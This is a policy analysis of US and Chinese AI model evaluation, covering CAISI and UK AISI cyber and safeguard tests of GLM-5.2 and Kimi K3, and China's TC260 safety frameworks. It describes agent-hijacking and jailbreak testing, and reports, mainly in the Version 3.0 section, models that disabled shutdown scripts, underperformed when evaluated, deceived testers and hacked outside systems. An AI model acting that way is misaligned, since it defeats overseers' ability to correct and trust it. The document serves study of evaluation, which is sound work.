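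For the capability tests, the American models ran with their system-level safeguards switched off. These safeguards are separate filters around a model, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests. CAISI did not remove the refusals that each model had learned in training, so the scores may still understate what some models can do. Refusals probably did not lower GLM-5.2's score on hacking tasks, because it refused none of the tasks that CAISI checked for them.

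The main cyber test was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed. It uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each one, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful attack it can. There are 16 levels of success, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own program on the target. A model's score is the percentage of these levels it achieves across all 41 vulnerabilities.

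GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent. Reproducing a crash also earns credit, so this score does not mean that the model fully broke into a fifth of the targets. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that GLM-5.2 never managed to run an attacker's own program in the later British and American tests.

The table gives some of CAISI's results, in percent. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview are Anthropic models, and GPT-5.5 is from OpenAI.

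| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build attacks on browser software | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite software tools in another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported faults in public software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
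| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

The two software tests show why private questions are useful to an evaluator. GLM-5.2 came within six points of GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, but was 36 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. The tasks differ in other ways too, but developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

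### Turning scores into a lag

CAISI also combines the results into one number for each model, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. In a school exam, the method estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. CAISI treats models as the students. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

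p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI measures a model's capability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply its odds of succeeding at a task by ten. A model succeeds half the time when its capability equals the task's difficulty.

In May, CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high, so it would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving.

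CAISI then finds the American model with a similar score and counts the months between the two releases. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, although DeepSeek's own choice of tests suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made the Chinese model look worst. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, in overall capability, a gap of about six months. In cyber capability it matched Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a gap of about four months.

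A single score leaves out some of what matters for risk. Under the formula, a more capable model has a better chance on every task, but Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by 16 points on ExploitBench and lost to it by five on the hacking puzzles. The overall score also includes competition mathematics, which has little to do with attacks or weapons. A lag in months is more useful for tracking the race than for judging whether a model is dangerous, because a model can trail the leaders by eight months and still be capable of serious harm.

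### Hijacking and safeguards

In CAISI's agent-hijacking test, an AI agent works in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. Testers plant an attacker's instructions in one of these and record whether the agent carries out the attacker's task, fully or in part.

The testers used 31 publicly known attacks and, for each combination of model, task and hiding place, picked the strongest one on a practice set before the real test. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. The testers then used an automated system that searches for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist these longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American models. This result is fairly weak evidence because it comes from only one attacker task and one hiding place.

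The cyber safeguard test consists of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose. CAISI made the purpose obvious because security professionals have legitimate reasons to ask many of the same questions. It recorded how often each model complied, with and without publicly known jailbreaks, and how much relevant detail the answers contained. Detail matters because a jailbroken model may comply but give a useless answer. GLM-5.2 refused most requests, even with a jailbreak, and jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed.

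GLM-5.2 no longer refused hacking work when CAISI presented it without a malicious explanation. The model refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks it was given this way. Its safeguards seem to respond more to how a request sounds than to what the work could do. This result is also relevant to what Chinese content training teaches a model to refuse.

CAISI asked each model a private set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 complied more often than the American models and gave more detail, though it complied less often than other Chinese models.

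CAISI ran these tests with all public filters switched on for the American models, but ran the Chinese models as downloaded, with no added filters. The results fairly represent what someone gets by running GLM-5.2 on their own machine, but Z.ai's chatbot, which CAISI did not test, may behave differently. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can also remove its refusals, so even a very good safeguard score would offer limited reassurance, and the capability results matter more.

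### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out between those dates. The evaluators ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* reports that K3 scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the leading American models. K3 never managed to run an attacker's own program, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

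The other test, "The Last Ones", simulated an attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best models finished it in six or seven.

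The evaluators concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run network would be a harder target. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

The work is a substantive exchange between US and British government evaluators. Both fear cyberattacks and measure how far a model can get through one, so they could issue joint findings. CAISI also ran ExploitBench and other tests in Inspect, a testing program that UK AISI maintains. UK AISI also tests models independently, on narrow cyber skills at four levels of difficulty and on longer simulated attacks. It had already tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro this way and planned to test K3 too. UK AISI reported that a wider group, the International Network for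 Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, met in Seoul in July to work on best practice.

Even close partners have trouble producing comparable scores across reports. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24 percent in the joint one, which does not explain the difference. The joint report's average for leading American models, 76.2 percent, is also far above the 57.2 percent that Mythos Preview scored in CAISI's report. Either newer models raised the average or the testing conditions changed. To compare results across governments, evaluators would have to agree on which models to average and how to test them, as well as on the test itself.

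### What happens after a test

Neither assessment has a pass mark. CAISI reports how a model compares with others but does not name a score at which a model would be too dangerous to release. Moonshot published K3's weights after the assessment, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

NIST expects its agreements with American developers to encourage "voluntary product improvements", but it has announced nothing that obliges a company to make them. A model that crosses the executive order's threshold becomes eligible for early government access, which the developer can decline to give. The order also expressly rules out using its testing provisions to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The developer therefore decides whether to release a model. Officials can use what they learn from testing to decide what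 the government should do, such as which networks to protect first.

A private warning before release could persuade a company to delay a model or tighten its filters, and the agreements exist partly for that purpose. Transformer may therefore overstate its case when it concludes that American vetting "has little influence over real outcomes". But the test results are secret, so outsiders can't check how often warnings have this effect. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects to relying on "institutional faith" in place of verifiable evidence.

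### What the published tests leave out

The published evidence is much stronger on hacking than on weapons. On ExploitBench, testers can see whether an attack works. CAISI's biology test measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is right. A model that confidently gave a detailed but wrong answer would look more dangerous than one that gave a short, correct answer. The science questions in the GLM-5.2 report include biology and chemistry, but they test academic knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon.

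DualChem, Scale's test, partly fills the gap in chemistry. It has 600 questions on subjects such as designing and making molecules, with both harmless and harmful uses, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale tested about 30 leading models, which were generally about 50 percent accurate, and the best reached about 67 percent. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. Because DualChem is a written test, it cannot show whether a novice would succeed in a laboratory.

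CAISI's mandate does not include nuclear or radiological weapons among its examples of "demonstrable risks". But the centre works with the Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, so other parts of the government may test for nuclear and radiological risks in classified tests.

Loss of control is a larger gap. CAISI's mandate does not mention it, and neither July assessment tests for it, though several of the tests are related. The network simulation shows whether a model can carry out a long attack by itself, a skill that an AI system escaping human control might use, but the model is following the testers' instructions. The hijacking test examines whether an outsider can take over an agent. CAISI also looks for "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems and has published a research post on agents that cheat in evaluations. None of this work measures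 how likely a model is to evade monitoring or resist being switched off when it hasn't been told to.

Agents have already gone beyond their instructions during tests. UK AISI has disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. The Decoder reported that OpenAI models tried to hack into Hugging Face, the site from which CAISI downloads open-weight models, in the same week as the Kimi K3 assessment. CAISI may have looked for such behaviour in its unpublished evaluations of American models, where testers have the most access, but public records do not show whether it did.

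## The view that the two governments test different things

A model could pass China's filing test even if it gave working instructions for a nerve agent, and repeating separatist slogans would not lower its score in CAISI's hacking tests. Several analysts of Chinese AI policy think this contrast reflects a basic difference in what the two governments mean by AI safety. Their argument is mostly about the harm that each government fears. They say less about the other parts of an object of evaluation (the quantity, the pass mark and the decision), although these also strengthen their case.

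### A different harm

Alex Colville of China Media Project argued in July 2025 that the two governments test different things. He was replying to Western researchers who increasingly believed that Chinese and foreign ideas of AI safety were converging. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Colville accepted that the CAC's standards protect users in some ways, but argued that they "prioritize the political security of the regime". The CAC is directly under the Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department, so controlling information is a large part of its job.

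Colville's best evidence is a set of sample test questions that went on sale in 2024 as a supplement to the content standard. A body with a key role in drafting the standard helped write them. The questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and negative foreign opinion of China as a possible national security risk. Academic research and public art can count as "terrorism and extremism". American evaluators also worry about terrorism and national security, but they have very different cases in mind. The regulator keeps its own questions secret, but the samples suggest how people close to the drafting understood the list of risks.

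Colville also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, a subject that the sample questions treat as a threat to national unity. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and praised the government's efforts to protect ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model suggested some programmes but also promoted government-sponsored ones. One question to three models is only an illustration, and Alibaba's answer shows that companies do not all apply the rules in the same way.

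Channing Lee extends the argument from the standard to Chinese politics generally in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), written for the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American group. Lee thinks Americans argue about safety versus speed, while the main Chinese argument is about control versus speed. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six categories of AI risk in a journal affiliated with the CAC. Chen began with political security and warned that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could set off unrest. He proposed remedies including stronger Party leadership and tighter governance of online information.

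A minister of state security could be expected to start with political security, so the essay is weaker evidence about what other Chinese agencies fear. Lee also acknowledges that the CAC's latest AI governance framework includes loss of control and biological risks. But official language about these risks can be ambiguous. When Xi visited Washington that month, he said that AI must stay under "human control". This sounds like a concern about systems escaping their operators, but Lee's question, "whose control?", suggests it could also be about which people control them.

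More recent evidence about regulators comes from *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an Asia Society collection on the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. Alvin Wang Graylin found that regulators were still focused "primarily on information security and content governance". People close to them described safety in those terms and paid comparatively little attention to weapons. Chinese AI companies generally treated safety as a matter of complying with the rules, and loss of control was largely absent from their priorities.

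Graylin's informants are anonymous, and some had an interest in the argument. Several told Graylin that American limits on computing power made Chinese developers less safe, which is also a reason to lift the limits. Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference and wrote another part of the collection, agreed that *anquan* had usually meant public safety and social stability in China, but thought this was beginning to change.

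### Weaker means of measuring catastrophic risk

A government might fear a catastrophe but lack the tools to test for it. In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, a Foreign Affairs article, Knight and Singer (2026) describe an American system in which developers, independent evaluators and CAISI all test models. They write that China "lacks the same technical infrastructure to measure and minimize catastrophic risks" because its regulators and companies have concentrated on keeping models in line with the Party's priorities.

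Chinese companies also publish little about their testing. According to the research group Concordia AI, only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety evaluation results alongside any release over the past year (cited in Thorbecke, 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*). Some developers may test without publishing, and Lee mentions reports that DeepSeek does so.

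The Chinese models' weak protections also fit the argument. Knight and Singer cite US government research in which common jailbreaks got harmful answers from a DeepSeek model 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for similar American models. In a later article, China Media Project described using a simple, years-old trick to get dangerous instructions from DeepSeek and Alibaba chatbots, and asked how a country "so fixated on AI regulation" could trail on such a basic problem. An obvious answer is that regulators were mainly checking for other problems.

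But weak protections do not prove that nobody was testing for these dangers. A company can test for a problem and fail to fix it, and jailbreaks work to some extent on models everywhere. The results also go out of date quickly. GLM-5.2, for instance, refused most openly malicious hacking requests in CAISI's 2026 tests, even with a jailbreak.

### A different quantity, pass mark and decision

The two tests also measure different quantities, since China's qualified rate is a kind of average, while a capability evaluation is meant to find the most a model can do. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* explains that finding dangerous capabilities means testing models "at the upper limit of their abilities". Testers may write careful prompts or give the model extra tools to reach that limit.

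A good average score offers little reassurance about catastrophic risk, because an attacker may need only one success. Chinese regulators could therefore have years of scores from more than a thousand services and still know very little about which of them could help an attacker.

The pass marks are even harder to compare, because only the Chinese test has one. The nearest American equivalent is the classified cyber threshold under the June 2026 executive order, but models do not pass or fail it. Even if Chinese officials explained why they set their pass mark at 90 percent, that would not help American officials decide how much hacking ability is too much.

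The last difference is how the results are used. Colville stresses that companies must file a model with the CAC before they can legally launch it, which is true of public chatbots, while American developers decide for themselves what to do about CAISI's findings. Lee argues that this makes Chinese companies worry more about forbidden political answers, which can damage their business now, than about dangerous capabilities, which are usually a more distant concern.

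### What this would mean for talks

If this view is right, an exchange between the two governments' evaluators might produce very little. Chinese officials would bring long experience with question banks and filing, and the Americans would want to discuss hacking tests and biological weapons. Knight and Singer argue that cooperation "is only as valuable as the technical infrastructure that both sides bring". Graylin expects proposals about loss of control to make no progress with Chinese regulators, but thinks proposals to stop criminals and terrorists from using AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks may do better.

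The first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly for a similar reason. The United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent diplomats who wanted to discuss American limits on chip exports. This is good evidence that the delegations had different priorities, but China's did not come to defend its content rules. China might have solved part of the problem by sending evaluators instead of diplomats.

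Talks could also do harm by making censorship look like safety work. Graylin describes the objection that China's agenda "could legitimize content-governance norms the United States opposes". If the two governments issued a joint statement in favour of "AI safety testing before release", the Chinese text would endorse *anquan* testing, and the CAC could present its filing test as an example. The United States would appear to approve of a system that checks what chatbots say about Taiwan.

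Colville, writing for China Media Project, cites an official commentary that said one purpose of an earlier CAC risk framework was to gain "international trust in safety and compliance" so that Chinese AI could expand abroad. Colville also argues that the Party's control of information is itself one of the dangers. Some AI safety researchers count AI that helps authoritarian governments shape public opinion as a catastrophic risk. On that view, the two governments' aims partly conflict, because a test that helps the CAC control public opinion adds to a danger that others want to reduce.

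Graylin calls the sceptics "right about motive but wrong about consequence". Beijing may want recognition for its rules, but a jointly recognised set of tests could still give Washington more information than it has now. Much would depend on the wording, because the CAC would find it much harder to defend political censorship with a statement that named particular harms, such as help with making biological weapons.

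None of these writers concludes that the two governments should avoid the subject. Colville thinks scientists and policymakers "are right to seek dialogue on AI's catastrophic risks". Knight and Singer go further and favour common safety baselines. They expect the two countries to keep defining risk differently, but think the countries can agree on a smaller set of severe dangers that clearly threaten both. They compare this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers while meeting shared safety standards.

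Their main precedent is gene editing. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, China punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of genes that pass to children, and set up a national ethics committee. Knight and Singer note that many of China's rules now match those in Europe and North America, "at least on paper". The case shows that China can adopt foreign safety norms when a scandal makes the danger plain. It is less useful as a guide to joint testing, because the countries only had to agree that a practice was wrong, not how to measure it.

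Singer was more optimistic a month later. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) wrote that the two sides had expected different conversations in 2024, but that recognition of the most extreme risks was "no longer one-sided". Singer wanted new talks to start with how to test for those risks.

### Problems with the comparison

The case for this view depends heavily on comparing China's filing test, which is a legal condition for launching a product, with CAISI's evaluations, which are a voluntary research programme. The filing test doesn't show whether China also tests capabilities elsewhere, and it does. A fairer comparison would set China's binding rules beside America's, and Chinese capability testing beside CAISI's.

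Some of the contrast also reflects older regulatory habits. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026) points out that both countries have treated generative AI much as they treated the internet. China wrote many detailed rules focused on controlling information, while the United States relied on markets, lawsuits and mostly voluntary measures. China might therefore have made its first AI test a content test whatever its experts thought about biological weapons.

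The American side is not entirely voluntary either. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that the United States uses export controls as a "de-facto licensing regime" for its most capable models, deciding which ones the public may use. These controls are separate from CAISI's testing and from the June executive order. But if MacCarthy is right, the contrast between required Chinese approval and American advice is too simple, because both governments can hold back a model, and the American one does so for reasons of national security.

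MacCarthy also thinks that China's review of AI content before release is "easily adaptable" to other dangers. This is half right, because the filing system already gives officials a list of companies, access to the companies' models and the power to delay a launch. They could use all of these to enforce a test for dangerous capabilities, but they would still need the test.

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) gives examples of this expansion. China's early rules were about controlling information, but regulators have since used the same tools to label AI-generated content, restrict companion chatbots and begin developing safeguards for AI agents. None of these measures is a test for weapons or loss of control, but they show that the CAC's concerns can grow beyond political speech without a new regulator or a new system of law.

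A difference between mandatory rules is also weak evidence of a difference in what experts know. CSET's translation of the 2024 forerunner to the content standard lists Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institution, among the drafters. Knight and Singer report that the laboratory tested 18 models for catastrophic risks in 2025. Colville mentions that two scientists who contributed to the standards had also written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan, and takes this as a sign that the standards reflect how China generally understands AI safety. It is at least as good a sign that some of the same people work on both content security and catastrophic risk, and could discuss biological weapons with an American evaluator if their government allowed it.

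The view therefore describes what the Chinese state requires more accurately than what Chinese experts can discuss. Its defenders can reply that requirements matter more. Lee argues that the Chinese researchers who study catastrophic risk have much less authority than the security and industrial agencies, so an agreement among experts might not affect which models reach the public. But American evaluators cannot block a release either.

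### What would refute it

A change to the filing test would refute this view most clearly if the CAC required companies to measure how much their models could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and delayed a launch because of the result. The two governments would then fear some of the same harms and measure similar quantities. A leaked or published copy of the regulator's own tests could also refute the view if it showed that officials already do this.

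Regular capability testing by another Chinese state body would also be strong evidence against the view, especially if officials acted on the findings. A research paper from a state laboratory would be weaker evidence, because it might not affect policy. Speeches, pledges and risk frameworks would be weaker still, since Colville and Lee already accept that Chinese officials and companies talk about catastrophic risk.

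The contrast between the two governments' testing would weaken if US evaluators also scored models on their political answers, particularly if those scores influenced which models the US government would buy or allow.

The prediction that talks would yield little is easier to test. It would be wrong if evaluators from the two countries met and either side then changed how it tested for a specific danger, such as a model helping someone make a pathogen. A joint statement without any change in testing would not show whether the prediction was right, and one that left "safety" undefined would strengthen the sceptics' case.

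## The view that catastrophic risk is already a shared subject

TC260, the committee that wrote China's content test, has also written documents about terrorists using AI to make weapons and about models that resist shutdown. Observers who think catastrophic risk is already a shared subject rely heavily on these documents. The documents are better evidence than speeches because many organisations contribute to them and standards drafters later work from them.

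The main document is the AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of risks and countermeasures that TC260 has updated every September since 2024. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) was intended partly to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative and build agreement with other countries on managing risk. No version is legally binding. But the CAC has not rushed to issue new binding rules since those on generative AI, and it keeps its influence partly through these yearly updates, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

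### Version 2.0: weapons knowledge and off switches

Version 2.0, released in September 2025, covers nearly thirty risks, including loss of control over "knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". The drafters feared that extremists and terrorists could obtain this knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that a modern model inevitably absorbs knowledge with both peaceful and military uses during training.

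One proposed countermeasure is to keep sensitive data about these weapons out of training, which applies the filing standard's "safe in, safe out" approach to a different harm. But a model that never trained on a recipe for a nerve agent might still look one up, which is the route that worried the drafters, or work out some of the steps from ordinary chemistry. A developer that followed the advice would still need a capability evaluation to find out how much help its model would give.

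To address loss of control, version 2.0 calls for developers to ensure that people keep "final decision-making authority" at critical stages. It also suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. An inspector could check that these features exist without learning whether a model could get around them.

Chinese experts close to the process thought the new material was important. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, called it a "major leap" in the logic of governance, according to the state newspaper China Daily. In a commentary on the CAC's website, Wang included the long-term survival of humanity among the things the framework is meant to protect. Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the document had brought existential risks into policy.

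Colville had argued that an earlier framework was partly meant for foreign readers. Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 was mainly for a domestic audience, although it has an official English translation and a few calls for international cooperation. They thought so because TC260 released it during a Chinese cybersecurity event, not at the United Nations a week later, and because the first version had already led to Chinese standards. They still expected control of political content to remain the priority in binding rules.

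### Version 3.0: models that deceive their testers

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, is more specific about loss of control. It describes models that break rules to complete a task, acquire system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide what they can do, and refuse users' instructions.

A box in the text gives examples from industry reports. Some models, when told to shut down, changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others detected that they were being evaluated and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Models trying to raise their test scores also broke out of their test environments and hacked real external systems. The last example resembles the July incident in which OpenAI models tried to hack into Hugging Face. The drafters conclude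 that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt a system and to trust a safety evaluation.

When Xi said AI must stay under "human control", Lee asked whose control he meant. In this passage, at least, the drafters clearly mean people's control over a machine. They worry about the same behaviour that Western researchers study as loss of control. But control still has a political meaning too. Sheehan and Singer point out that, for the Party, an AI system that escapes human control also escapes the Party's control.

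The preface raises the possibility that AI could improve itself and develop faster than people can predict and control. The section on cyberattacks covers AI that lets unskilled attackers carry out complex operations, and agents that start an attack on their own while pursuing a legitimate goal. The framework's general aims include a commitment by China to study norms on catastrophic AI risk that could gain consensus.

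The list also includes models that attackers trick into producing illegal information, and cutoffs of chip and software supplies, blamed on export controls by "certain countries." An American official could agree with the paragraph on deceptive models but object to the one on export controls.

Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names the CAC's own data and technology centre among the drafters and says the work took place under the CAC's guidance. The CAC had already flagged loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology, as AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, reported on 10 September. Xi had also spoken about loss of control at the World AI Conference in July. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of official statements compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that campaigns on the dangers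 of advanced AI, quotes his call for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". Version 3.0 lists the same four things, in the same order, under its principle on preventing loss of control. The subject therefore has backing from the top, although a Chinese committee would also repeat a leader's phrase on a subject it did not take seriously.

Version 3.0 asks developers to match their precautions to the level of risk, which depends on where a system is used, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. According to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the state broadcaster's website, developers should build safety into each stage from design to withdrawal. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which also helped draft the framework, described a three-part evaluation system in which companies test themselves,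 outside bodies verify the results, and regulators make spot checks. Tests should also change as the technology does.

Companies have some reason to take version 3.0 seriously. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains that it is "not mandatory" but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when overseeing AI products.

### From framework to law and standards

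Chinese law has changed less than the framework. In October 2025 China revised its Cybersecurity Law for the first time since 2017 and added an article on AI, Article 20, which commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical guidelines, and strengthening risk monitoring, evaluation and oversight. The article is in a chapter about what the state will promote. *AI Safety in China* found that it creates no new binding duties for developers and does not address specific dangers such as AI-assisted hacking. In practice, it serves as a legal basis for later AI rules, as The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* explains.

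Standards have moved faster. Ten days after publishing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks, and a draft national standard followed on 15 July 2026. It applies to AI applications, such as a medical assistant or a system that runs machinery, rather than to models themselves. According to China Briefing, a publication for foreign businesses, the assessor first classifies an application by the setting where it is used, the task it performs, and how capable and autonomous it is. The assessor then considers how likely and how serious each harm would be, and assigns one of five levels: low, general, relatively serious, major or extraordinarily major. The five risk domains are computer systems, information, the physical world, cognition and ethics.

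The strictest applicable level decides the overall grade. If assessors rate an AI system in a chemical plant as low risk for information but major risk for the physical world, its overall grade is major. The filing test, by contrast, has one pass mark for the whole sample. A rule based on the worst case suits catastrophic risk much better than one based on an average.

But an assessor grades the application, and could do so without testing the model inside it. The draft is also a recommended standard, though China Briefing expects that it could eventually support stricter filing or licensing for applications with high grades. If that happened, the CAC would base a decision on the severity of a possible harm, but it would still need a way to measure how much a model contributes to that harm.

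### What 44 documents had in common

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground more systematically. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, standards, company white papers and the papers that developers release with their models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to see how each country describes AI risks to its own people.

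Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read each document line by line in the original language and tagged the relevant passages by risk and by approach to governance, 241 of them Chinese and 189 American. They called the overlap on a topic strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if it partly agreed but had important differences, and weak if most of it showed different understandings or priorities. Two of them rated each topic independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They did not calculate how often different readers tagged a passage the same way, so the ratings depend a good deal on their judgement.

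| Overlap | Risks | Approaches to governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users not knowing how a system works; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing different groups together |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; systems that fail in unusual conditions; systems that are hard to explain | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing and registration; watermarking |
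| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

The strongest agreement is therefore on ordinary product safety. "Dangerous capabilities", the category closest to catastrophic risk, gets a moderate rating, which averages quite different results. Siddiqui and colleagues found "quite strong overlap" on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although American documents mentioned them more often, and some overlap on AI-assisted hacking. Concern about models that copy themselves or evade oversight was much more common in American texts. Chinese documents contained little about persuasion as a dangerous capability, even though the CAC has long regulated services that could mobilise the public.

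The two countries also placed the same danger in different categories. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, included hazardous chemicals in a set of safety tests, but under content security, alongside gambling and pornography. Those tests check whether a model will produce forbidden text about chemicals. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was concerned with uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what someone could already find on the internet. Siddiqui and colleagues found that both countries wanted evaluations before and after release, but that the content of those evaluations differed, "though with increasing convergence".

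The study's evidence from both countries is now dated. It leans heavily on Biden's order, which Trump later rescinded, and 161 of the 189 American passages come from the executive branch. Its Chinese evidence about weapons was thin to begin with, and TC260 left one important source, the weapons passage in TC260-003, out of the later national standard. The researchers finished their analysis in June 2024, before the first version of the governance framework came out. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 have since put weapons and disobedient models back into official texts, so a repeat of the study would probably find more overlap on dangerous capabilities, though it might find no more overlap in what evaluators measure.

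### What the governments have put on the agenda

Official talks have produced much less detail than the framework, and model testing has hardly come up in them. The Geneva talks of May 2024 led to no programme of work on testing. Later that year, Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva dialogue with this agreement. The agreement concerns a catastrophic risk, but it is a promise about how the two militaries will use AI and doesn't require either side to evaluate a model.

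For the next two years, the two governments did not formally discuss AI risk. When Xi met Trump in South Korea in October 2025, Xi mentioned "good prospects for cooperation" on AI and other subjects, but the American side did not acknowledge discussing AI.

In May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that Trump and Xi had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and would set up an intergovernmental dialogue. The announcement gave no agenda. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the goal was to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals, but the Chinese text does not mention this goal. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, spoke more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety. Neither man mentioned model testing, though Bessent's goal would be hard to pursue without a way to tell which models are powerful enough to worry about.

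Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September, during Xi's visit to Washington, that the first meeting had just taken place. SCSP reported that the White House then announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". As SCSP describes them, neither announcement mentioned model testing. Xi spoke of jointly preventing the misuse of AI. Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and resisted new limits, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

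The incident channel could run into the *anquan* problem again. In September 2025, TC260 published a guide to AI emergencies that sorts incidents into content security, data security and cyberattacks, with four levels of severity. The most serious level includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. American officials would probably expect a call about an agent that had hacked into a power company, and might be surprised by one about a fake video. The two governments would need to agree on what counts as an incident for the channel to be much use.

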